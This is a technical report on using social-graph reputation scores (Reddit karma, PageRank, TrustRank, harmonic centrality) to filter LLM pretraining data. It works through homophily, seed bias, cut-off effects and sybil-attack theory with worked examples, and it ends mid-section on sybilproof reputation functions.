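# Reputation scores from social graphs as filters for AI training data, and their effects on model values

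## What a reputation filter is and where training pipelines already use one

Large language models learn from text, most of which comes from the open web. The web holds more pages than any developer can use, many of them spam, near-copies of other pages, or machine-generated text, and developers must choose among them. No team of people can read billions of pages, and running a capable model over all of them is expensive, so developers look for signs of a page's value that are less expensive to check. One such sign is whether other people have linked to the page, upvoted it, or followed or vouched for its author. This report calls any such act an *endorsement*. A *reputation filter* keeps or drops training text according to how others endorse its author or site. In its pure form, it works without any person or program reading the text.

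A reputation filter is appealing because a web crawler finds links to far more pages than it fetches, and some of the pages it does fetch are junk. Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away, supplies the raw material for most open training datasets. Nagel (2023), one of its engineers, reported in the lecture slides *Common Crawl* that an average monthly crawl captured 3 billion pages, which linked to more than 25 billion distinct addresses. In October 2017, the crawler ran into a single cluster of spam sites and captured 56 million pages from 70,000 domains, 1.5% of that crawl.

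In mathematics, a *graph* is a set of points, called *nodes*, with lines, called *edges*, between some of them. In a *social graph*, the nodes are people or sites and the edges are endorsements. *Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) uses a social graph with 13.9 million nodes and 439.6 million edges. Each node is a web host, such as wikipedia.org, and each edge represents links from one host to another. The paper scores every host by its position in the graph and gives each document the score of its host, so a careful essay and a page of boilerplate on the same site get the same score.

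Two things make it harder to infer quality from social graphs. People endorse people like themselves more often than chance would predict, which sociologists call *homophily*, so a high score may partly reflect membership of a large and busy group. One person can also open many accounts under fake identities, called *sybils*, and have them endorse each other with almost no effort.

Reputation enters training data in three forms. A *raw count* adds up votes, stars or followers and weights them equally. A *spreading score* also depends on who gave each endorsement and who endorsed that person, so reputation passes along the edges of the graph. An *imitation classifier* is a small program that learns from text people once endorsed and rates new text by its resemblance to that text, even if nobody has voted on the new text.

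### Raw counts: Reddit karma and WebText

The best-known filter based on a raw count was used to build the training data for GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI collected pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, and kept a page only if the link had received at least 3 karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). The resulting dataset, WebText, contained 8 million pages and 40GB of text. OpenAI took the karma as a rough indication that other users had found the link interesting, "whether educational or funny". It used karma because filtering a whole web scrape by hand would be "exceptionally expensive", according to a passage of the GPT-2 paper reproduced in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*.

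Three karma is a low bar, but the filter also required someone to post the link on Reddit, and that requirement excluded more pages than the votes did. A page that nobody posted had no score, so it was dropped along with the pages that Reddit's users disliked. The rule therefore selected for what one site's users cared to share with each other. Those users voted on what belonged in a particular forum that day, without considering what a language model should learn.

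OpenAI never released WebText, but independent researchers rebuilt the pipeline. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models and data, extended the copy in *OpenWebText2* to cover all Reddit submissions from 2005 to April 2020, again with a minimum combined score of 3.

### Spreading scores: Common Crawl's priorities and Nostr's web of trust

A raw count of links gives a link from an abandoned blog the same weight as one from a national library. PageRank, the classic remedy, scores a node by the share of time a random walker on the graph would spend there if it occasionally restarted. If the walker always restarts at nodes that someone has chosen in advance to trust, called *seeds*, trust spreads outwards from them. PageRank is one kind of *centrality*, a measure of how important a node's position is.

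Common Crawl has used such scores for most of its history to decide what to fetch. According to Nagel, it computed its own PageRank from 2008 to 2012, relied for some years on rankings donated by the search engine blekko, and has used *harmonic centrality* since 2017. Harmonic centrality measures how close a domain is to all the others. Every other domain adds 1 divided by the number of links on the shortest path from it to the domain being scored, so a domain one click away adds 1, one two clicks away adds a half, and one with no path adds nothing. Nagel says harmonic centrality resists link spam better than PageRank does.

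The score limits how many addresses the crawler can take from each domain. In 2022 the limit was 35 million for a domain at the top of the ranking, and 1,000 for a domain below rank 64 million or one the crawler had never seen. Common Crawl's engineers also use the ranking to identify spam, by looking for domains that combine a poor rank with an enormous number of subdomains. In a graph from 2021, one of the worst offenders was 6suqmv2.site, which ranked about 34 million and had 993,576 subdomains. The blogging service blogspot.com had over 5 million, but it came more than two million places further down the list of suspects because it ranked 24th on the web. Being less suspicious of well-connected sites is probably right here, though it puts new sites at a disadvantage.

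*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study from the Common Crawl Foundation, suggests that centrality is at best a weak guide to good text. Ostendorff simulated a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the available pages. Visiting hosts in order of harmonic centrality collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as visiting them at random, depending on which of ten text classifiers was used to measure quality. A crawler that knew each host's quality beforehand would have collected 4 to 8 times as many. The centrality ordering also reached fewer top-level domains (the endings of web addresses, such as .uk or .org), 223 compared with 422 for the random ordering.

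Ostendorff found a similar pattern in the real crawl. Across 5.65 million hosts, the correlation between how fully Common Crawl had fetched a host and the share of its pages that a quality filter accepted was −0.08. However, the crawler's designers wanted a broad sample of the web for many uses, of which training language models is only one. A central host may also be worth visiting for the links it leads to, a benefit these simulations did not measure. Still, the crawl comes before every other filter, so later classifiers cannot recover pages that the crawler never fetched.

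Marketers have noticed that Common Crawl scores sites, and they hope that a better score means more frequent crawling and therefore a larger place in training data. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026), a post on Common Crawl's own blog, confirms that the crawler uses both harmonic centrality and PageRank, and describes a free tool that lets site owners look up these scores for about 18 million domains. Burns thinks language models cite some sites so often probably mainly because those sites have genuine authority, but he leaves open how much a larger place in training data contributes.

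Outside AI training, the clearest example of a spreading score is Nostr, an open social networking protocol with no central operator to ban spammers. Every user publishes a signed list of the accounts they follow. OpenSats' *Web of Trust* explains how a reader's app can fetch the lists published by people the reader follows, score every other account by its closeness to the reader in the follow graph, and mute or demote posts from accounts that are too distant. The idea dates to the early 1990s, when users of the encryption program PGP vouched for one another's keys in person. Some Nostr apps compute the scores themselves, while others use a service such as Vertex, which computes a PageRank personalised to the user.

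Because each reader is the seed of their own graph, two people reading the same servers see different posts. Buying ten thousand fake follows doesn't help a spammer reach a reader whose contacts follow none of the fake accounts. The same rule also hides posts by an honest newcomer whom nobody near the reader in the graph follows yet. That is tolerable for a single reader, and other readers' filters will make different mistakes. A training filter applies one set of scores and one *cut-off*, the score below which text is removed, so its mistakes affect everyone who later uses the model.

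### Imitation classifiers: GPT-3 and DCLM

Votes run out quickly, since most pages have none. OpenAI's answer for GPT-3 was to teach a program what endorsed text looks like. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained a simple statistical classifier to tell WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from raw Common Crawl pages. It works from the words in a document and returns a score *s* between 0 and 1. They then drew a random number for each document from a Pareto distribution, a distribution in which large values are rare, and kept the document if the number exceeded 1 − *s*. With the setting they chose, a document's chance of survival works out at

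(2 − *s*)^−9.

The filter always kept a document with a perfect score. A document scoring 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, one scoring 0.5 had less than a 3% chance, and one scoring 0 had about a one in 512 chance. Filtering reduced 45TB of compressed text to 570GB.

Karma therefore shaped GPT-3's training data in two ways. It helped define which text the classifier scored highly, and it selected WebText2, an enlarged WebText that went directly into the training mix. WebText2 made up under 4% of the tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) in the collected datasets, but Brown and colleagues gave it 22% of the training mix. As a result, training went through WebText2 almost three times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. Brown and colleagues thanked the people who had upvoted the content in their acknowledgements.

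Another imitation classifier is still in wide use. It comes from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), in which Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a data-selection contest around a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. For their own entry, they trained fastText, a fast classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 bad ones. They drew the bad examples at random from lightly cleaned web text. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and half from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Li and colleagues joined each Reddit question to its highest-scoring answer, and kept the pair only if the question scored at least 0, the answer scored at least 5, and the page had at least three comments. They then ran the classifier over the web text and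 kept the top 10%.

After training on this selection, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) scored an average of 41.0 on 22 benchmark tasks, where 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score. It scored 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia and 34.7 when they came from OpenWebText2. So Reddit's votes on links gave the weakest result of the mixtures tried, while its votes on answers contributed to the strongest. It is hard to tell how much the votes on answers contributed, because half of the winning examples were synthetic and nobody had voted on them. The format of the examples may explain the result. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that the good examples are mostly instructions and question-and-answer text rather than encyclopedic or book-style prose. If format is the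 reason, the classifier passes on a style of writing more than a community's judgement of what is true.

### Which of these are history

WebText dates from 2019 and the GPT-3 filter from 2020. Their immediate successors, The Pile and RedPajama, are also old now, and *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) lists both among past public datasets. The Pile's builders dropped web pages that did not resemble WebText, and RedPajama's builders filtered pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia.

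Current open datasets mostly rate the text itself. For FineWeb-Edu, one of the most popular, a language model graded 450,000 web documents for educational value from 0 to 5, and a smaller model then learned to predict the grades. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a training run on this data, reports that a cut-off of 3 removed about 92% of the original. Nemotron-CC combines several classifiers and sorts documents into five tiers of quality; both *daVinci-LLM* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) draw on it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pool of 252.6 billion web documents. Hand-written rules cut it to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates cut it to 9.7 billion. The developers then repeated the better documents more often. They knew that the number of copies of a document, a rough popularity count, is a weak sign of quality, but they gave up that signal to get a clean pool.

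Ostendorff says that current quality signals are based only on the text, apart from domain blocklists and collections that start from a social graph, such as the open copies of WebText. That is right about the filters' direct inputs, but karma still affects filtering indirectly. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a fully documented training run on about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web. The run relied on the quality filtering already done for the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu datasets and added little more, chiefly a rule that kept only FineWeb-Edu documents with an educational score of at least 3, about a quarter of them. Votes on a forum for simple explanations thus still influence what a 2026 model learns, and Common Crawl's link scores affect which pages were available to select. These examples all come from open datasets. Li and colleagues noted in 2024 that details of training data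 were becoming rarer even for models with public weights, so reputation may play a larger or smaller part in commercial pipelines than in open ones.

### How a choice of authors can reach a model's values

A reputation filter can change the mix of opinions in training text, although no one designs it to do so and no step in the process refers to opinions. Suppose, with invented figures, that one community writes 20% of the pages in a pool, and that the filter keeps 10% of its pages and 40% of everyone else's. Out of every 100 pages, 2 of the community's and 32 of the others' remain, so the community's share falls from 20% to about 6%. If its members also think differently from other people about, say, religion, authority or animals, the mix of opinions shifts too.

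A language model learns to continue text the way its training text tends to continue, so changing who wrote that text can plausibly change what the model treats as normal, what it brings up first, and how it behaves. Such a change is a *value side effect* if the filter's designers did not intend it. The argument holds only if endorsement correlates with group membership, group membership correlates with values, and the shift survives the later stages of training, in which developers shape the model's conduct directly. Any of these conditions can fail in a given case, and some of the changes may be welcome, as when a filter removes fraud or abuse.

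Who a filter drops, what abilities the model loses, and how its values change are separate questions. The first can be answered without training a model, by comparing the authors in the data before and after filtering. Gururangan, Card and colleagues did this in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) by running a rebuilt GPT-3 filter over school newspapers. Measuring the effect on ability requires training two models that differ only in the filter, and the result can depend on the amount of training compute. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, given enough passes over small pools of up to 10 billion tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered pool than on any of five filtered versions.

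Measuring a filter's effect on values requires the same pair of models but different tests, and developers have studied this effect least. Li and colleagues evaluated their datasets on 53 tasks, which they acknowledge do not cover fairness, multilinguality or safety. A filter that did best on those tasks could have changed a model's opinions a lot or not at all, and the scores would be the same.

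## How homophily and the choice of seeds decide who passes: the mathematics

Filtering by a score that spreads trust through endorsements can shrink a group's share of training text even if the group writes as well as everyone else. How much it shrinks depends mainly on how often each group endorses the other and on which seeds the trust starts from. A small example with invented numbers shows both effects, and studies of simulated and real networks help to judge how far they apply beyond the example.

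### PageRank and its seeded versions

*The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) introduced PageRank as a mechanical way to rate web pages by the human attention they attract. Its random walker is a web surfer, who usually follows a link on the current page and occasionally restarts at a random page anywhere on the web. As Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write it,

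r(p) = α · Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α) · 1/N.

Here r(p) is the score of page p, the sum runs over every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of links on page q, and N is the number of pages. The *damping factor* α, normally 0.85, is the chance that the surfer follows a link. So each page divides 85% of its score equally among the pages it links to, and all pages share the other 15% equally. Since every score depends on other scores, a computer starts from a guess and reapplies the formula until the results settle, which takes about 20 rounds.

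Seeded versions change only the last term, replacing 1/N with d(p), the chance that a restarting surfer lands on page p. In *personalised PageRank*, every restart goes to one person or a few chosen nodes, the seeds. A node then scores exactly zero if no chain of endorsements leads to it from the seeds.

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, built a seeded score for file-sharing networks, where people download files from strangers and some strangers serve fakes. Each user i subtracts the bad downloads from the good ones for every other user j, and counts a negative result as zero. Dividing by i's total gives c(i,j), the fraction of i's trust that goes to j. The trust that the whole network places in j is then

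t(j) = (1 − a) · Σ c(i,j) · t(i) + a · p(j),

where the sum runs over all users i, *a* is a constant below 1, and p spreads the restarts over some "pre-trusted" users. This is PageRank with weighted links. Anyone who has not yet rated a download counts as trusting the pre-trusted users. Kamvar and colleagues suggest using the network's designers and its first few members as seeds, since they have the least reason to wreck what they built. They also wanted newcomers to start with no advantage, so that a cheat gains nothing by coming back under a new name. They call the choice of seeds important, but leave the question of how to choose them to others.

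TrustRank applies the same idea to web spam, relying on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. To find seeds, they ran PageRank with the links reversed, which favours sites from which a surfer can reach much of the web. They took the top 25,000 sites, discarded those that no major web directory listed, and inspected the first 1,250 of the remaining 7,900 by hand. They kept only the 178 that were free of spam and controlled by a clearly identifiable authority, such as a government body, university or company. They required such an authority because it made a site less likely to turn to spam later.

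TrustRank worked well against spam. Gyöngyi and colleagues sorted the sites into 20 bands by score and checked a sample from each. The top five TrustRank bands contained virtually no spam, while almost 20% of the sampled sites in PageRank's second band were spam. But 13.2 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so they scored zero for trust whatever they contained. Gyöngyi and colleagues thought this did little harm, because such sites appear low in search results anyway. It matters more in a training filter, where a cut-off would remove all of them. Their seed rule is also sensible for building a stable list, but it favours institutions over personal sites and forums, so trust starts with one kind of author.

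### A worked example with two groups

Suppose group A has 80 authors and group B has 20. Every author in A gives 5% of their endorsements to B and the rest to A. Every author in B gives 60% to B and 40% to A. Both groups are homophilic, because authors who ignored group membership would give 20% of their endorsements to B.

Let *b* be B's share of the total score and *t* the share of restarts that land in B. With damping at 0.85, the surfer is in B after a step either because of a restart there or because a link led there:

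b = 0.15t + 0.85 · [0.60b + 0.05(1 − b)].

Collecting the terms in *b* gives

b = (0.15t + 0.0425) / 0.5325.

In ordinary PageRank, restarts fall evenly on all 100 authors, so *t* is 0.2 and B, with 20% of the authors, gets 13.6% of the score. If every seed is in A, *t* is 0 and B gets 8.0%. If restarts are split equally between the groups, B gets 22.1%. The calculation does not include writing quality. B may deserve more or less than 20%, but its deficit here comes entirely from who endorses whom.

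B loses share because its authors endorse A more often than A's authors endorse B. If every author gives the same number of endorsements, 8% of all endorsements go from B to A and only 4% go from A to B. A raw count would already leave B with 16% of the endorsements. PageRank lowers B's share to 13.6% because it weights each endorsement by the endorser's own score, and B's authors, who give B a larger share of their endorsements than A's authors do, have lower scores. Without restarts, B's share would fall to 11.1%.

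If people endorsed each other without regard to group, placing all the seeds in A would lower B's share of the score by only three points, from 20% to 17%. With homophily, moving from even restarts to seeds in A lowers B's share by 5.6 points, because trust that starts in A mostly stays in A. If the groups never endorsed each other, B's share of the score would equal its share of the restarts.

A filter that counts votes from a single site is an extreme case of seeding, because trust starts with that site's users and travels only one step. OpenAI's karma rule for WebText worked this way. If all the voters belonged to group A, group B would receive 5% of the votes.

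### Seed bias on the real web

The formula for *b* is linear in *t*. B's share is 8.0% plus 28.2 percentage points times the fraction of restarts that land in B. Likewise, on any graph, a score computed from a mixed set of seeds is the average of the scores each subset would give alone, weighted by the number of seeds in each subset. Wu, Goel and Davison used this theorem in *Topical TrustRank* to argue that TrustRank favours the communities that supply the most seeds. If there are more sports seeds than image-processing seeds, sports pages gain, and if a spammer tricks a sports site into linking to a spam page, that page may outrank a good page on image processing.

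They checked this on a crawl of 65 million pages from January 2001, using as seeds 194,000 pages that volunteers had listed in the Open Directory, a catalogue of the web arranged by subject. They split the scores of the 50 most trusted pages into the parts contributed by each of 17 topics. "Reference", "Regional" and "Games" dominated, and these were also the topics with the most seeds. Although the seed list was a thousand times longer than TrustRank's, about 80% of the pages in the crawl got no trust because no path led to them from any seed, so the scores could not distinguish among them.

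Wu and colleagues addressed this by computing a separate trust score for each topic and adding the scores, so that a topic with few seeds counts as much as one with many. They tested the method on 350,000 Swiss sites, 3,589 of which a search company had labelled as spam. Ordinary PageRank put 90 of the spam sites in the top ten of 20 bands, TrustRank put 58 there, and the topic-balanced score put 42. Splitting the seeds at random into groups of the same sizes as the topics put 55 there on average, so most of the improvement over TrustRank came from grouping by topic.

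On this evidence, spreading the seeds more evenly does not necessarily make a filter easier to fool. But Wu and colleagues measured spam, and did not check whether honest authors in small communities fared better. They also point out that equal weights promote everything in small communities, including spam.

A longer seed list may help too. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, at Peking University, found that small seed sets strongly bias the top results towards the seeds, and that a large set chosen automatically can do better than a small, carefully chosen one. In the example, though, size alone doesn't help B, because a thousand seeds in A leave *t* at zero, just as ten would. For B to get 20% of the score, about 43% of restarts would have to land in B, more than twice its share of authors.

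### What a cut-off does to the gap

A search engine can show a low-scoring page further down the list, but a training filter with a cut-off removes it, which widens the gap between the groups. How much the gap widens depends on how scores vary within each group. We assume that they follow a *log-normal* distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 on the natural log scale in both groups. An author one standard deviation above the median then has about 2.7 times the median score. The groups differ only in their averages, which follow from the shares above. The average author in B scores 63% as much as the average author in A with even restarts, and 35% as much with all seeds in A.

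If the filter keeps the top 10% of all authors, the results are as follows.

| Where restarts land | B's share of the score | Authors in A who pass | Authors in B who pass | B's share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on all authors | 13.6% | 11.3% | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| Only in A | 8.0% | 12.2% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Half in each group | 22.1% | 9.5% | 11.8% | 23.7% |

When all the seeds are in A, B makes up a fifth of the authors but less than 3% of those admitted. A member of A is about nine times as likely to pass as a member of B, although A's average score is only three times B's. The gap in pass rates is larger because a high cut-off falls in the upper tail of both distributions, where a modest shift in the average greatly changes the number of people above the cut-off.

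With even restarts, B's share of the admitted authors therefore falls as the filter gets stricter, from 14% when it keeps half of all authors to 9.5% when it keeps a tenth and 6.4% when it keeps a hundredth. Developers often keep only about a tenth of their pool, as in the DCLM selection, though that filter scores the text and ignores links.

The assumption of equal spread may be wrong. Suppose that restarts are even, the averages stay the same, and only the spread of scores within B changes. If B's standard deviation is 0.75, B's share of the admitted authors falls to 5.7%. If it is 1.5, the share rises to 12.3%. At that wider spread, B would make up 22% of those admitted by a filter that kept only the top 1%, which is more than its share of the population. A group with a low average and a few celebrities can therefore do well at the very top, even though its ordinary members still don't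 pass.

Mathematicians have studied the top end of these distributions in *preferential attachment* models, where a network grows one node at a time and each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. The scores then follow a power law, meaning that the fraction of nodes scoring above r falls roughly as r raised to a negative power. The size of that power, the *tail exponent*, determines how rare very high scores are. *Attribute network models, stochastic approximation, and network sampling and ranking algorithms* (Antunes, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) proves that if links point only from newer to older nodes, PageRank has the same tail exponent in every group, while the average score differs between groups. This gives some support to treating the groups as alike except in their averages. It also suggests that the log-normal example overstates the damage at very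 strict cut-offs, because with equal exponents the minority's share of the top ranks eventually stops falling.

The answer changes if endorsements are mutual, like friendships. Borgs, Henning and colleagues (2026) proved in *Power-law hypothesis and (un)fairness of PageRank on undirected multi-type PAMs* that the tail exponents can then differ between groups, depending on the groups' sizes and how strongly they attract each other. When the exponents differ, the group with the thinner tail makes up a vanishing share of the highest scores. So whether a minority remains represented among the top scores may depend on whether endorsement runs one way, as with links and follows, or both ways.

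### Simulated networks with stars and strangers

The two-group example fixes the endorsements in advance. In a growing network, the popularity of some nodes affects whom newcomers endorse, and this can make homophily more harmful or less. Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, simulated this with mutual links. Each newcomer chooses whom to link to with a probability proportional to

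(number of links the candidate has) × (homophily weight).

The weight is h for a candidate from the newcomer's own group and 1 − h for one from the other group. At h = 0.5 people ignore groups, at h = 1 they link only within their own group, and at h = 0 they link only to the other group. Karimi and colleagues ranked nodes by their number of links, so their results apply most directly to raw link counts. In networks with mutual links, though, the number of links also approximates PageRank.

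For a minority of 20%, the damage is worst around h = 0.8 and disappears at both h = 0.5 and h = 1. At h = 0.8, most of the majority's newcomers don't link to the minority, and the majority's most popular members attract links from some of the minority's newcomers. At h = 1, the two groups no longer compete for links, and their members gain them at the same rate. Below h = 0.5, the minority gets more links than its size would suggest, because the larger group favors linking to the smaller one. At h = 0, the minority has half of all the link ends.

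Karimi and colleagues work out one case that is close to a training filter. With a minority of 20%, h = 0.8 and ten links per newcomer, a cut-off meant to keep the top 10% of nodes keeps only 8% of the minority. The loss is much milder than in the two-group example, where 4.7% of B passed under even restarts. The effect has the same direction in both cases, but its size depends heavily on the model, so we can't assume the example's percentages apply to a real dataset.

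Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, made the links directed and ranked the nodes by PageRank itself. Their networks had 2,000 nodes and about 6,000 links. Some nodes were more active and created more links, and the targets of all links depended on popularity and group, much as in the earlier model. The minority's size ranged from 10% to 50%, and each group's homophily varied separately from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The researchers generated ten networks for each combination and compared the minority's share of the top ranks with its share of the population.

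The majority's homophily affected minority representation most. Minorities were often under-represented when the majority preferred its own group (a homophily setting above 0.5) and often over-represented when the majority preferred the other group. For instance, a minority of 10% was under-represented on average when the majority's homophily was at least 0.7 and at least as high as the minority's. In a statistical model that predicted the minority's over- or under-representation from the settings, the majority's homophily had an importance of 0.61, the minority's homophily 0.31 and the minority's size 0.08.

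A group under-represented in the top 5% of nodes usually stayed under-represented until the cut-off included about 80% of all nodes. Espín-Noboa and colleagues also tested each of the two mechanisms without the other. Popularity alone, a rich-get-richer process, made scores moderately unequal without producing unfairness between groups, while homophily alone was enough to produce it.

These models fit some real networks better than others. Karimi and colleagues measured homophily only slightly above neutral among 280,200 computer scientists linked by joint papers. Women were 22% of the scientists and a slightly smaller share of the top ranks. Among 1,853 physics papers from two subfields, homophily was extreme, at 0.8 for the smaller subfield and 1.0 for the larger, and the smaller subfield was badly under-represented. But Espín-Noboa and colleagues ran PageRank on a citation network of the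 same size from the same two-subfield dataset, keeping the direction of each citation, and a model with no homophily fitted the ranking best. The same body of papers can therefore support different conclusions, depending on whether the analyst counts links in both directions or follows citations one way.

The two networks closest to web data were 1,224 political blogs from the 2004 US election, where left-leaning blogs were the minority, and Wikipedia pages on 3,159 US politicians, where women were the minority. A combination of popularity and homophily fit both networks best. Hyperlinks therefore seem to follow the pattern that hurts minorities in the simulations, though two small networks are weak evidence about a web of billions of pages. The model also gives every member of a group the same homophily and allows only two groups, whereas real authors belong to many groups at once.

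### How a small gap can entrench itself

We have assumed so far that scores do not affect later endorsements. In practice, people tend to endorse what they come across, and search engines and recommenders show them what already scores well, so high scores can bring more endorsements and rise further. A training-data filter might start such a loop if developers rerun it every year on fresh crawls and people increasingly find sources through models trained on the filtered text. It cannot do so if developers apply it only once, to an old archive.

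To put this into the example, let A's authors give B a share of their endorsements equal to a quarter of B's latest score share. (A quarter reproduces the original 5% when B holds 20% of the score.) B's authors go on giving 60% to B. If *b* is B's share in one round, its share in the next round is

(0.15t + 0.2125b) / (0.49 + 0.2125b).

With even restarts, B's share falls from 13.6% to 11.4%, then 10.5%, and settles at about 10%. The top-10% cut-off would then admit B at a rate under 5%. With all seeds in A, B's share falls from 8.0% to 3.3%, 1.4% and 0.6%, and continues towards zero. With restarts split equally between A and B, B's share rises slightly, from 22.1% to 23%.

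The difference comes from the restarts. If they are spread evenly, B is guaranteed about 6% of the score even if A stops endorsing it. B loses that guarantee when all the seeds are in A, because its score then depends on endorsements from A, which in this setup depend on B's score.

The collapse depends on the example's assumptions. If the share of endorsements A gave B were more than about 58% of B's latest score share, instead of 25%, B would survive even with every seed in A. If A's authors kept the 25% rule but gave B a further fixed 1% of their endorsements, because some of them find B's work without any ranking, B would settle at about 3%. And if scores had no influence on endorsements, B's share would not shrink after the first round. The example shows why it matters how strongly endorsements follow scores, but the actual strength has to be measured.

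Simulations of recommenders also suggest that the loop can have different outcomes. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares a minority's share of the top 10% of nodes by PageRank before and after various algorithms recommended new links. When the majority was homophilic, the change in this share depended on the minority's size and homophily.

### When homophily does not hurt a minority

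Suppose restarts are even and every author gives the same number of endorsements. B then gets its fair share, meaning the same share of the score as of the authors, exactly when the number of endorsements from B to A equals the number from A to B. In the example, B would have to give itself 80% of its endorsements instead of 60%. Then 4% of all endorsements would cross in each direction, and B would get exactly 20% of the score, whatever the damping factor. Above 80%, B would be over-represented.

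A small group can be strongly homophilic and lose nothing if it favors its own members enough to offset being mostly ignored by the majority. Espín-Noboa and colleagues found the same pattern. When both groups preferred their own kind, a minority was treated fairly only if its homophily was higher than the majority's. Two groups of equal size and equal homophily were also treated equally. A minority gains when the majority seeks out its members, as it might with experts. Antunes and colleagues describe directed networks in which sampling nodes by PageRank finds members of a rare minority that sampling at random, or by number of links, mostly misses.

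In Karimi and colleagues' model, complete separation protects a minority because each group competes only with itself, but under a seeded score it is the worst case for any group without a seed, since no trust can reach it. A language community whose sites link only to each other would score tolerably under ordinary PageRank but get nothing if all the seeds were English-language institutions. Personalised scores avoid this for readers who belong to the minority. If all the restarts land in B, B gets 36% of the score. But a training filter is not built for a particular reader, so someone has to choose one set of seeds for everyone.

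Turning inward also has drawbacks. Karimi and colleagues simulated the spread of news through their networks and found that it took far longer to pass between the groups once h reached 0.9. In *Stronger together?* (2024), the "homophily trap" is the range in which a minority worsens its position in the network by further preferring its own members, which fits the dip around h = 0.8. A community in that range might have to become much more closed before its rank improved. A filter that rewarded communities for endorsing themselves would also reward a ring of sybils.

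## What theory says about fake accounts, and why defences also cut off small communities

A ring of fake accounts and a close-knit honest community can look the same in a social graph, because members of both endorse each other heavily and receive few endorsements from outside. Computer scientists have proved since the early 2000s that a graph-based score can limit fakes only if it starts from accounts that someone already trusts. The limit then applies equally to honest people whom the holders of those accounts don't know.

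### Why someone has to check identities

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur named the problem and asked whether a computer that knows others only through messages can tell how many separate parties it is dealing with.

If no trusted agency certifies identities, a computer can test newcomers itself. Two parties can do more work than one, so the computer might ask every identity to solve a puzzle within a time limit or to store a large file. But a cheat with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members. The computer also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise the cheat can use the same machine to solve puzzles under one name after another, without limit.

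The alternative is to accept anyone whom enough existing members vouch for, much as PGP users did. If newcomers need ten members to vouch for them, a cheat who controls ten accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of new ones. Even a cheat with a single weak machine can get multiple identities accepted if honest members check newcomers at different times. In a network of 1,000 honest members, the cheat can present a different identity to each of 100 groups of ten, and all 100 identities will be accepted.

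To keep out fake accounts without an authority, a network would need members with nearly equal resources. It would also have to test all identities at the same time and require more members to vouch for an identity than there are cheats. Douceur thought no large open network could meet these conditions. He also noted that the authority can be implicit. For example, a system that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the organisations that assign those addresses. Web graphs get some protection in the same way, because registering a domain usually costs money, but subdomains and accounts on most forums are free.

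Raw vote counts have the least protection against fake accounts. Mohaisen and Kim (2013), in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, point out that even very popular items in a recommender system get votes from only about 1% of honest users. An attacker with slightly more fake accounts than that can therefore outvote all the honest users who vote on an item.

### What free names cost newcomers

When new names are free, a cheat can also escape a bad record by starting again under another one. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) summarises Friedman and Resnick's economic analysis of this problem, which found that if pseudonyms are easy to get, a community has to distrust newcomers, and that this is wasteful.

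Suppose a member can gain 10 by cheating someone once, after which nobody will deal with them again. If the community welcomes newcomers as warmly as members in good standing, the cheater can take the 10, rejoin under a new name and repeat. To remove the temptation, the community must treat newcomers worse than established members by at least 10 in total. Every honest newcomer bears this loss too, even if nobody ever cheats.

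One solution, from Friedman and Resnick, is to give each person a free name that they can't replace. They showed how to build such names with standard cryptography, but the issuer still has to know who already has one, which requires the identity check that Douceur thought unavoidable.

In a training filter, the newcomers are new sites. If the filter passes sites with no endorsements by default, a spammer whose domain falls below the cut-off can register another. If it rejects them by default, it drops a new blogger's work until other people link to it. No starting score avoids both problems. Prost simulated honest researchers on a publishing network and gave new accounts a score at about the 27th percentile. Even then, 23% of the honest accounts would have ranked higher if they had abandoned their records and started again. If new accounts had started at the median, about half would have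 ranked higher by doing so.

### Why a score needs a trusted starting point

Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function is sybilproof, apart from trivial cases such as giving everyone the same score. A function is *sybilproof* if nobody can raise their standing by creating fake identities. It is *symmetric* if renaming the nodes leaves the scores unchanged, so that only the pattern of endorsements matters. Raw counts, ordinary PageRank and harmonic centrality are all symmetric.

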